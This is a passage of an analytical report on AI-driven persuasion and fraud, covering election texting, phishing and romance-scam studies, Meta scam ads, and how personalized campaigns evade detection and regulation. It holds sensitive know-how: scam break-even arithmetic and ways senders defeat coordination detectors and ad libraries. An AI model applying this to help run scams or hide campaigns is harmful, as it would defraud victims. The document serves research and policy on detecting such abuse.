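Tadepalli concludes that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the world. He argues that experiments are persuasion on "easy mode", because people volunteer their attention for a long conversation and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. AI can out-argue champion debaters in a paid chat, but a canvasser's hardest task is to keep people from closing the door. Linch reaches a similar view less confidently, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of an average person and that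 of an average professional. He gives more weight to AI's apparently small influence in the world than to its success in experiments.

Both judgments are based partly on not having seen large effects. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts, uncovered by the watchdog group Midas Project, that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. He doubts that they convinced anyone, but nobody measured whether they did.

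Small effects can still decide close elections. In the optimistic version of the texting example, 2,200 votes from a million texts could settle a nearly tied race. But the campaign would have to be lucky enough to pick that race, and the other side can buy the same software. An advantage this small matters most when only one side has it, perhaps because the other lacks money or has refused to use AI.

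Another reply is that covert influence may succeed without anyone noticing. This is plausible for small effects, since a shift of half a point could not be detected in polls that missed by four points. It is less plausible for large effects, which would have to go undetected in polls, voting records and experiments. The Reddit comments show that AI accounts can pass unnoticed among people who argue for fun, but unnoticed messages may not work. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, the AI had the access that a propagandist would want and still had almost no effect.

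The tools are also improving. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were no more persuasive than real campaign ads, and slightly less persuasive on one measure. A year later, a team with some of the same members found that newer models were more persuasive than the ads. David Rand, who has worked on several of the main studies, said in an article on AIhub that there was "little question" that chatbots would become more important in campaigns.

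But better arguments improve only one step of the calculation. Doubling the persuasive effect would raise the yield of a million texts from 23 votes to 45, while raising the reply rate from 1.7 to 10 percent would raise it to about 133. The main thing to watch is therefore whether people start asking chatbots for political advice on their own. Over a billion people already use AI, and when a voter asks it whom to support, no sender has to reach them or get their attention. For now, the field evidence on elections fits Simon's view that turning persuasive ability into real influence is the harder part. Fraud is the likely exception, because a scammer can profit from a handful of replies.

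## Fraud, where a few victims pay for millions of messages

A fraudster who finds 23 victims with a million messages could get rich, whereas the 23 votes won by a million texts would rarely decide an election. Two of the losses in the texting example also matter less in fraud. A victim has to stay persuaded only until the payment goes through, rather than until election day. No rival campaign is messaging the same person, although a bank or a relative may step in.

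Fraudsters can tell whether they have succeeded by whether the money arrives, whereas a campaign rarely learns how anyone voted. They also risk little by lying. A charity caught lying loses donors, but a fraudster already uses a false name and can replace it the same day. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams, cites an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05 percent of the perpetrators.

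### How many victims it takes to break even

A fraud makes money when

victims × loss per victim > messages × cost per message + replies × cost per conversation

Suppose a scammer sends a million tailored messages at 3 cents each. One percent of people reply, and talking to each of them costs $5 in wages. One in every 1,000 who reply eventually pays the scammer $10,000. The scammer makes a profit of $20,000 from ten victims. The table shows what happens if a better message doubles the response rate, or if AI cuts the cost of conversation by 90 percent.

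| | Messages | Conversations | Income | Profit | Victims needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | 8 |
| Twice as many replies | $30,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $70,000 | 13 |
| Cheaper conversation | $30,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $65,000 | 4 |
| Both | $30,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $160,000 | 4 |

Doubling the replies more than triples the profit, but only if the extra people are as likely to pay as the others. If they are half as likely, the scammer gets 15 victims instead of 20, and the profit stays at $20,000.

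Cheaper conversations also change whom a scammer talks to. At $5 per conversation, a reply is worth pursuing only if the chance of a $10,000 payment is better than 1 in 2,000. At 50 cents, the threshold falls to 1 in 20,000, so the scammer can afford to keep talking to people who seem wary.

Real losses can be much larger than $10,000. Americans filed 181,565 complaints about cryptocurrency scams in 2025 and reported losing $11.366 billion, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). That is an average of about $62,600 per complaint, enough to pay for 2 million messages at 3 cents each. The typical victim probably loses less, since a few huge losses raise the average and people who lose a lot have more reason to complain.

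### What phishing experiments found

In phishing, a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to get people to click a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. Early language models were worse at it than skilled people. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested phishing emails on 112 people. Up to 44 percent of recipients clicked the link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with up to 79 percent for emails that people had written using psychological techniques.

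Some of the same researchers then built a tool that looks up public information about a person, writes them an email and records whether they click. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 101 people recruited around universities, who had signed up for targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would send simulated phishing. Of those who got an ordinary spam email, 12 percent clicked, compared with 54 percent for an email written by human experts, 54 percent for the AI's emails, and 56 percent for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same rates.

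Heiding and his co-authors conclude that the AI performed on par with experts, but each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference could be more than 20 points in either direction. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering research jobs to students from any field, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. So a good message for the group did as well as individual ones, at least among people with this much in common.

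In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. AI-tailored emails got clicks from 10.0 percent of recipients, compared with 3.7 percent for a generic email written by AI and 4.1 percent for a generic email written by a person. The tailored emails cost about 3 cents each.

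The researchers say that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but most of the generic emails went to staff about whom a web search had found nothing, so the comparison is between different kinds of people. Small groups of staff who did have public information online also got generic emails, and their click rates ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 percent, with an average of about 6. The AI's tailored emails had a click rate roughly 70 percent higher than that average. Since only about 600 people in these groups got a generic email, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 140 percent.

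Some of that gain may come from what the emails were about. The tailored ones were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations. One of the generic ones was a fake password reset, much like those in the university's earlier training.

More information about a person didn't make the emails work better. Staff with the most public information about them clicked on about 6 percent of the tailored emails, and the others on more than 12 percent. When the AI had a long profile, its emails used fewer of the concrete details and were less related to the person's interests. But people with a large public presence may also be more careful, and they clicked slightly less on the generic emails too.

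A human still did much better than the AI. A senior security researcher, given the same information as the AI, spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, and 24.2 percent of them clicked. The AI emails came from small open-weights models, whereas Heiding and colleagues had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of its time. A current model would probably narrow the gap.

The participants probably explain much of the difference between 54 percent and 10 percent. Heiding's volunteers had just signed up to receive emails, and many were students who might want a research job. The German employees had received a warning about phishing, with training material, at least a week earlier. Neither rate is a good guide to what a criminal would get from strangers. The German emails were also exempt from the university's spam filter, an advantage a criminal wouldn't have.

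Older people are a common target, and in 2025 Reuters tested chatbot-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers. Its reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, according to MediaPost. About 11 percent of the volunteers, or roughly 12 people, clicked. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that two emails by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude drew clicks, while those by ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. So few people clicked that the results can't be used to rank the chatbots. The test also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that such emails can work on older people but not that AI made them work better.

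In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The least detailed emails mentioned only the person's workplace, and the next levels added their name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project. Each added level raised the odds that people said they would click by 28 percent, roughly doubling them from the lowest level to the highest. Among those who wouldn't click, fewer said they would report the most detailed emails and more said they would just delete them, so a tailored scam might go unnoticed for longer.

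These people knew the emails were fake and were only saying what they would do. They had also supplied the facts themselves, but details still backfired when the AI used them vaguely or in a way that didn't fit how their workplace operates. A scammer who has to guess the facts would make more of these mistakes.

### What a click is worth

Heiding and colleagues also estimated whether AI phishing would pay. They assumed that a victim loses $136 and that between 0.6 and 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a payment, with a middle value of 2.35 percent. The expected income per email is

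0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72

where 0.538 is the unrounded click rate for the AI's emails. They put the cost at 5 cents plus a minute of someone's time. Building the tool would cost about $16,000, which a phisher in a country with low wages would recover after 10,213 emails.

That result depends heavily on the 54 percent click rate. At the 10 percent that Czybik and colleagues found, an email brings in 32 cents, and the break-even point rises to about 90,000 emails. If only 0.6 percent of clicks led to a payment, each email would bring in 8 cents and cost 14, so the phisher would lose money. The payment rates are guesses based on legitimate online businesses.

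The most quoted figure from this analysis, that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, refers to profit per hour of human work. In the most favorable case for human experts, they earn about $6 an hour more than an ordinary wage, while the automated tool earns about $339 more. The gap is mostly because the experts spend 30 minutes on each email. Profit per email is less than twice as high with AI, at about $5.60 compared with $3.10. AI therefore helps fraudsters most when they have many people to write to.

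Tailoring seems worthwhile for a fraudster even if it raises the click rate by only 70 percent. In the German study, that increase meant about four extra clicks per 100 emails. Writing those 100 emails cost $3, or roughly 70 cents per extra click, while a click is worth $3.20 under the middle assumptions of Heiding and colleagues.

### A week of friendly messages

Phishing usually takes one click, but a romance scam can take months. Gressel and colleagues studied scams in which a scammer befriends or courts the victim by text, then introduces a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal organizations run these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are trafficking victims. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders, most of them former low-level workers.

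In one operation with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the first two stages, finding people and winning their trust. These workers followed scripts and noted each person's job, family, daily schedule and investment experience. Their team then decided whether the person was worth pursuing. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they or their colleagues used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had it translate and polish their own. Some organizations had begun using AI to vary their opening messages or to let one worker handle several chats at once. None of the interviewees described a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

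The researchers then tested whether AI could win people's trust without a human operator. For seven days, 22 volunteers each had platonic text conversations with two partners they believed to be human. One was a university staff member trained in the scammers' methods, and the other was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 installed it for the AI, and four for the human. Volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores (P = 0.007).

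The difference is striking, but it is imprecise because it comes down to six people. The two partners also recommended different apps. The human partners had six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice. The volunteers sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI, and one called it "a very good listener", so constant attention may have mattered more than skill. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Ten other people dropped out before the end, which might have affected the result if they found the conversations tiresome.

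Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that organizations hadn't automated more because trafficked workers still cost less than AI. That may change. At Claude Haiku 4.5's prices, writing 500 short replies would cost about $2 if the model had to read 4,000 tokens of earlier conversation each time. Software that calls the model several times per reply would cost more, but still far less than victims lose. Police raids on the compounds give their owners another reason to switch to AI.

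### On Meta, the platform does the selecting

Meta's delivery system finds people who are likely to click on fraudsters' ads, as it does for other advertisers. The best evidence is internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz described in a November 2025 investigation, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

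Together, those estimates imply that a fraudster pays about 0.13 cents each time someone sees an ad. At that price, a victim who loses $136 pays for about 100,000 showings, and one who loses $62,600 pays for almost 50 million.

According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are also likely to see more of them, because Meta's system adapts its selection of ads to people's interests. If a man worried about his pension clicks on a fake investment ad, the system treats the click as a sign of interest and may show him ads from other fraudsters who don't know he exists. This can happen without anyone at Meta intending it. The documents that Horwitz describes don't show how many more scam ads such people see or how much more money they lose.

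Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95 percent chance that they were committing fraud. It charged other suspected fraudsters more for their ads. Higher prices should drive out the least profitable scams, but even if the price doubled, one victim's $136 loss would still cover the cost of about 50,000 showings. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests of the policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

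Stone also said the documents gave a selective view of the company. One widely reported estimate was that scams and other banned ads would bring in 10 percent of Meta's revenue in 2024, or $16 billion. Stone said this figure was too high because it included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected one. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58 percent in 18 months.

A second article, by Horwitz and Engen Tham, suggests that the number of scams depends partly on how hard Meta tries to stop them. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19 to 9 percent of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and the share rose to about 16 percent by mid-2025. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

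### How much reported fraud involves AI

The FBI received just over a million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of that. IC3, the FBI's complaint center, attributed $8.6 billion in losses to investment scams and $929 million to romance scams. A romance scam that ends in a fake investment could fit either category.

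For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports more than 22,000 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of all losses. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes scams more lucrative, because about 70 percent of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI.

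The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. A victim can recognize a fake video of a celebrity afterward but can rarely tell whether ChatGPT wrote a text message. If the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied are typical, AI had some part in far more than 4 percent of losses. But it may have only corrected the grammar, so neither figure measures how much less people would have lost if scammers had no AI.

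### Do criminals test their messages?

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to detect AI-written text in malicious and unwanted emails. They calibrated their detectors on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by April 2025 AI was writing about 51 percent of spam but only 14 percent of emails in business email compromise, where a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. One possible reason for the difference is that these criminals send few emails and stand to gain a lot from each, so automated writing is less useful to them.

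Barracuda also says that attackers "appear to be" using AI to test different wordings, much as marketers do in A/B tests. Its evidence is that some of the emails are reworded versions of one another. But spammers may also reword emails to get past filters that look for copies. Barracuda doesn't show how many people responded to each version or whether the senders switched to the best one. Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategies.

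Large numbers of ads are equally ambiguous. The consumer group Which? describes an investment scam whose operators spent more than £21,000 on over 250 Meta ads in one month, using deepfakes of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. The fraudsters may have been comparing the ads or replacing ones that Meta had removed.

The table grades each case by what the evidence shows.

| Case | AI made the messages | Messages were personalized | Variants were tested | Selection was adaptive |
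|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious and unwanted email | Yes, about half of spam | Not shown | Suspected from reworded copies | Not shown |
| Scam compounds | Yes, with human workers | Yes, from the victim's own messages | Not shown, though managers share prompts that have worked | Yes, by hand: teams drop unpromising people |
| Starmer deepfake ads | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Scam ads on Meta in general | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, by Meta's delivery system |

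None of the four cases includes direct evidence that criminals tested message variants. Heiding and colleagues say their own phishing tool can learn from its results, but they didn't test that feature.

Criminals may be testing their messages despite the gap in the evidence. Researchers who collect scam emails can see what criminals sent but not who replied or paid. Fraudsters who advertise on Meta get the same reports on how each ad performed as other advertisers do.

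Testing would also be hard for fraudsters, even though payments measure their success directly, because payments are so rare. In the break-even example, ten people in a million pay. To detect a message that doubles this number, a scammer would have to send each version to about 2.4 million people, at a cost of about $70,000 per version. Detecting one that doubles the reply rate from 1 to 2 percent would take only about 2,300 recipients and $70 per version. A scammer who wants quick results therefore has to judge messages by replies, and may choose one that attracts twice as many people who will never pay.

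## Who can detect a campaign that shows everyone something different

When a sender writes a different message for each person, outsiders may not see the messages, whereas researchers who collect scam emails have at least seen those emails.

Most familiar checks rely on many people getting the same message. Neighbors who get the same misleading leaflet can compare notes, a journalist can print it, and a rival can answer it. A spam filter can compare a new email with ones people have already reported. If the bird charity sends 100,000 different emails, a supporter who thinks hers was misleading will find nobody else who got it, and the filter will find no near-copies. The message may also be gone before anyone complains. *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* (Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell, 2025) found 634,000 fraudulent or problematic ads over three months.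 For some types of fraud, more than two-thirds of the ads ran for less than a day.

### What a sender can't easily vary

Rewording a message costs about a cent, while opening a new bank account takes time and documents. Investigators can therefore look for things that stay the same when the text changes, such as bank accounts.

| What stays the same | What an investigator might find | How a sender could hide it |
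|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Three accounts placed about 70 percent of the ads for subscription traps in the study by Auer and colleagues | Buy or hijack more accounts |
| Payment | One card pays for many ads, or one bank account collects the money | Use intermediaries |
| Landing pages | Websites share servers, tracking services or code | Show reviewers a harmless page |
| Timing | Accounts post within minutes of each other | Spread the posts over several hours |
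| The claim | Different texts tell the same story | Tell it rarely, or vary the argument too |
| Testing | Many variants start together, then a few get most of the views | Test on simulated readers first |

Auer and colleagues also found that two phrases, one about ADHD and one about IQ scores, accounted for more than 80 percent of the subscription-trap ads. But they found the ads by searching for known phrases, so they would have missed a fraudster who reworded every ad.

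In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well rewording hides a campaign. They took real posts from up to 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram and added invented channels written by a language model, so they knew which channels belonged to the campaign. Each invented channel wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed a fictional story. The invented posts were never posted on Telegram.

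Software that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting did very well against campaigns with those features, but no better than chance once the campaign reworded its posts, dropped the links and spread the posts over six hours. *Beyond Content* (2026) argues that patterns of action are much harder to disguise than content. That may be true of an account's long-term habits, but software can easily randomize posting times.

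A program that looked for channels repeatedly making the same points, whatever words they used, worked better. It reliably detected campaigns that told their story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. When each channel told a vague story only once a day, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

A personalized campaign could be harder to find because it can vary the arguments as well as the wording. The bird charity's emails about volunteers, floods and a single bird have little in common except the request for money. Telegram channels are also public, whereas outsiders can't run the same comparison on private emails and chats unless recipients share them.

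### What recipients can see, and whether warnings help

A recipient knows what she received, but not what other people received or why she got this version. A warning could tell her some of this. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings on people with high or low scores for openness to experience. Each person saw 15 real political ads from Facebook, ten that suited their personality and five that didn't. Five of the ten matching ads, chosen at random, came with a pop-up that said the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you". People rated how persuasive each ad was on a five-point scale.

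| Study | People | Ads that didn't fit | Fitting ads with a warning | Fitting ads without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

On average, the warning removed about a quarter of the fitting ads' advantage. Its effect was statistically significant only in the last study (P = 0.046), and Carrella and colleagues judged it practically equal to zero in all three. I think that goes too far, because they treated effects of up to 0.126 points as negligible when the advantage itself was only about 0.15 to 0.21 points. A warning could have removed nearly half of the advantage and still counted as having no effect. The studies show that these warnings left most of the advantage in place, but they don't show that warnings are useless.

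The participants also knew that the researchers had matched the ads to a personality survey they had filled in, so they may have minded less than people whom a campaign had profiled secretly. Some may even have read the warning as a recommendation. In an earlier experiment in the UK, people were harder to persuade once they learned that a chatbot was hiding its purpose, which reflects worse on a sender than tailoring does.

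A warning system would also have to know which ads to flag. Carrella and colleagues already had their participants' personality scores, but a browser extension that flagged tailored ads for the public would have to profile its own users. Teaching people to spot these ads themselves avoids that problem. Carrella and colleagues cite a study by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues in which people got better at spotting tailored ads after learning about their own personality, but that study didn't measure whether the ads persuaded them any less.

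### What researchers can see

Researchers can examine what many people received, for example through an ad library, a public archive of the ads a platform has shown. Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to maintain one and to keep each ad available for at least a year after it last ran. The library must include the ad's content, who placed it, who paid, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. It doesn't have to include how many people clicked or bought something, so an outsider might see that one variant reached far more people than the others but not why.

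The law also makes an exception for ads that a platform removes because they are illegal or break the rules. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the library should not show the content, advertiser or payer of these ads. When a removed ad is a scam, this keeps it from spreading but hides the information researchers would need to connect it with other scams.

*Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), an audit by the Austrian research institute ÖIAT, found that none of the ad libraries run by Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat fully complied with Article 39. Google and Snapchat don't let people search the text of ads, so researchers can't look for a claim spread across accounts they don't already know about. TikTok and Google give an ad's reach only in wide bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000. One ad could reach eight times as many people as another in the same band, which would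 hide a campaign's shift toward the messages that tested best.

Meta came closest to complying, but Auer and colleagues found that when advertisers put several versions into one ad, Meta's library sometimes showed only one of them. Fraudsters use this feature to hide a scam among harmless versions, and these omissions would hide ordinary testing too. Meta also lets advertisers type anything as the payer's name, and 11,712 ads for fake jobs listed the payer as "1".

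Data donation lets people compare the ads they receive. Volunteers share the ads they see, usually through a browser extension. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) used 48,511 explanations of why people were seeing an ad, donated by users in Germany. In a sample of the ads, 48 percent of 351 Facebook ads and 9 percent of 438 Instagram ads were missing from Meta's ad library. The library also listed only age, gender and location as targeting criteria, although Meta had often told users that an ad reflected their interests or behavior.

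Donated data can show that a campaign varies its messages more easily than it can show how the campaign selects them. Suppose a campaign sends 10,000 variants to 1,000 people each, and 1,000 of the 10 million recipients donate their data. Together, the donors will have received about 950 different variants. Researchers could see that the sender was varying its messages, but with about one donor for each variant they saw, they couldn't tell which variants had worked or which kind of person received each one.

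Test accounts give researchers more control. Benzaamia and colleagues searched YouTube from four profiles with different privacy settings and found 11 ads that appeared on all four. In explaining why it showed an ad, YouTube cited search terms only to the profile with both personalization and search history turned on. The researchers also bought an ad and targeted it only by location. Google's ad library listed demographic and contextual targeting as well, and attributed all of it to the researchers. An outsider therefore can't rely on the library to separate the advertiser's choices from the platform's.

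Test accounts could also reveal whether a campaign chooses messages based on how each person responded to earlier ones. A researcher could sign up 200 accounts to the same mailing list, have a random half click on every email about money worries, and compare what the two halves receive next. A consistent difference would show that the sender was responding to clicks. On Facebook the same result would be ambiguous, because Meta's delivery system adapts to clicks whatever the advertiser intends. New accounts also lack the years of history that a campaign might use to choose its messages.

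### What platforms and AI companies can see

A platform has most of the data that researchers lack, including every variant and records of who saw and clicked on each one. It could use these to check whether an advertiser's harshest messages were reaching the platform's most vulnerable users. But it loses track of people when they leave, and Auer and colleagues found that investment scammers increasingly move their victims to messaging apps.

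Outsiders mostly have to trust what the platform reports. Under a US legal settlement, an outside reviewer checks how Meta delivers housing ads to different groups. But according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the reviewer works from totals that Meta supplies and has no special access to the company's internal data.

Platforms don't always act on what they can see. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to put in place measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still contest this finding. When the consumer group BEUC reported nearly 900 suspect ads on Meta, TikTok and Google, the platforms removed only 27 percent of them, according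 to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*.

AI companies can see the prompts that senders give their models to write messages. A prompt that contains a reader's fears and the click rates from the last round is much stronger evidence of the sender's purpose than the finished message. OpenAI and Anthropic use this kind of evidence in their published threat reports. But an AI company usually can't see whether anyone sent the message or how people responded, and it sees nothing when an open-weights model runs on the sender's own computers. Antonakaki and Ioannidis wrote their test campaigns with an open-weights model.

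### Why proof of AI authorship isn't enough

Detectors of AI-written text look for statistical patterns in a model's writing. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that these detectors have limited reliability on short social media posts in several languages. They are more useful for estimating AI's share of a large body of text, such as spam, than for determining whether AI wrote a particular email.

Watermarks and provenance labels don't require guesswork, but they need cooperation. A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's word choices. The AI company has to add it, and a sender can weaken or remove it by having another model rewrite the text. A provenance label is information attached to a file about how it was made. Google adds these labels to AI images made with its advertising tools, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Ireland puts pressure on Big Tech*. The label is usually lost when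 someone takes a screenshot of an image or copies and pastes text.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't show whether a campaign exploits people. Google and Meta both offer tools that write ad text for ordinary businesses, so AI authorship is normal. A sender can also exploit people with human-written messages by letting software decide who gets which. To show that the bird charity chose the flood email to exploit one supporter's loneliness, an investigator would need the other variants, her past responses and the rule that selected this email for her, all of which are in the charity's own records.

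### Why most alarms would be false

An investigator who looks for a pattern of testing instead of authorship will also pick up honest advertisers, who produce the same pattern. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) calls A/B testing a common practice and describes how advertisers then spend more on the version that performs best. Meta's delivery system automatically favors the best-performing variations, so even an advertiser who never planned a test may appear to have run one.

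How many alarms are real depends heavily on how rare manipulation is:

share of alarms that are real = b × r / [b × r + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the share of advertisers who manipulate people, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest advertisers it flags by mistake. Suppose 100 of 100,000 advertisers manipulate people, and the detector catches 80 of them. The first two rows use the false-alarm rates Antonakaki and Ioannidis found for Telegram channels when their software caught 80 percent of a campaign. For the other two rows, suppose 20 percent of honest advertisers test variants.

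| What triggers the alarm | Honest advertisers flagged | Manipulators flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning, frequent posts (f = 0.3%) | 300 | 80 | 21% |
| Similar meaning, rare posts (f = 16.6%) | 16,583 | 80 | 0.5% |
| Pattern of testing (f = 20%) | 19,980 | 80 | 0.4% |
| Pattern of testing and a false payer name | 200 | 64 | 24% |

The last row assumes that 80 percent of manipulators and 1 percent of honest advertisers give a false name, whether or not they test variants. Flagging only advertisers that show both signs misses 16 more manipulators but cuts false alarms by 99 percent. Human reviewers could check the 264 advertisers this flags, but they could not check 20,000.

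False alarms are also spread unevenly. In the hardest Telegram case, the software flagged 30 percent of the ordinary channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The groups were small, but the likely reason applies elsewhere too, since channels that repeat the same news sources look like a coordinated campaign. A platform that automatically suspended everyone it flagged would silence some political communities far more than others.

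Detection may get harder as more people write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also hid their campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a language model wrote the ordinary posts too. The ordinary channels in the simulation were about 40 times more alike than real ones, and every detector failed. The software that compared meanings could catch 80 percent of the campaign only by flagging more than half of the innocent channels.

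## Which rules and platform policies would slow the process

Some measures apply to every sender, so they slow the process even when no one has detected a campaign. Most of the measures that limit testing itself are still proposals or exist for other reasons.

| Step | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting facts | No ad profiling on sensitive data | EU law |
| Collecting facts | Separate consent for political targeting | EU law since October 2025 |
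| Writing | Bans on fraud and some political uses of AI models | Company policies |
| Delivering | Advertiser verification | Law in a few places, including Taiwan and Singapore; company policy elsewhere |
| Delivering | Limits on new accounts | Company policy at Google |
| Delivering | Large minimum audiences | Proposal |
| Measuring | Delayed or coarser results | Apple policy for app ads; otherwise a proposal |
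| Selecting | Tight caps on variants | Proposal; Meta has set loose ones |
| Any step | Liability for harmful manipulation | EU law since February 2025 |
| Any step | Liability for scam losses | Law for banks in the UK and Singapore; less settled for platforms |

### Personal data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bars platforms from choosing ads for people by profiling them on sensitive data, such as their health, religion, ethnic origin or political opinions. A campaign therefore can't have Facebook show different ads to people it has profiled as left-wing and right-wing. The ban doesn't cover emails or texts, and a delivery system that chooses ads based on clicks may sort people in much the same way without labeling anyone. The ban also restricts honest senders, since a diabetes charity can't aim its ads at people with diabetes.

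The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 sets stricter rules for political advertising. A sender may use personal data to target people online only if it collected the data directly from them and they gave separate, explicit consent to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, the sender may not profile them using sensitive data.

Parties and non-profits can still write to their members and subscribers without this consent, but only if they don't use personal data to select the recipients or "the messages they receive". Suppose the bird charity's newsletter asks readers to oppose a bill that would allow building on marshes. The charity can send every subscriber the same appeal. It can probably also test two appeals on random halves of the list, because splitting the list randomly doesn't use personal data. But it needs explicit consent from open-day visitors if it uses the record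 of their visit to send them a different appeal.

Senders that target people must disclose which groups they chose and why, what kinds of data they used, and whether they used an AI system. They must also keep records of how the targeting worked. Journalists, approved researchers and rival politicians can request the disclosed information for free, which would give them some of the evidence about a personalized campaign that outsiders otherwise couldn't see.

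The rule removes only the gain from matching messages to people, which ranged from nothing to about 70 percent in the experiments by Tappin and colleagues. A campaign without consent would still keep the full gain from testing messages on a crowd.

The regulation's effect on real campaigns is hard to measure because the largest platforms stopped selling political ads instead of complying. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024 (Euronews, 2025). Meta called the requirements "unworkable" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), and its ban took effect on October 6, 2025. The regulation took full effect four days later, according to Pulse Z, which adds that the consent rule makes it nearly impossible to build a legal database of potential voters.

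Meta's ban restricts charities more than the law requires, because it also covers ads on social issues. European charities had been spending millions of euros a year on ads to push for political change and find supporters, according to Who Targets Me's *Meta and Google’s Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe*.

The bans have worked unevenly. Before the September 2026 election in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt, parties spent effectively nothing on digital ads. A few hundred ads mentioning parties still ran on Meta, but they reached few people and hardly any came from official campaigns (Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026)). In Ireland, politicians' ads were still running on Meta almost a year after the ban, and Meta rejected them when someone pointed them out (The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite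 ban introduced last year* (2026)).

Far more ads got past the ban in Hungary. Liberties' *Hungary Monitoring TTPA DSA Phase II* (2026), which covers the months before the April 2026 election, found that candidates' ads, proxy pages and AI-generated campaigns continued on Meta "at scale", often without a political label. Spending and targeting aren't disclosed for ads without that label, so the public could see less than before the ban. Liberties' *Hungary Monitoring TTPA DSA Phase III* identifies covert outreach to influencers as the main risk on TikTok and warns that outsiders can see little of what happens there. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes the platforms' failures in that election as systemic.

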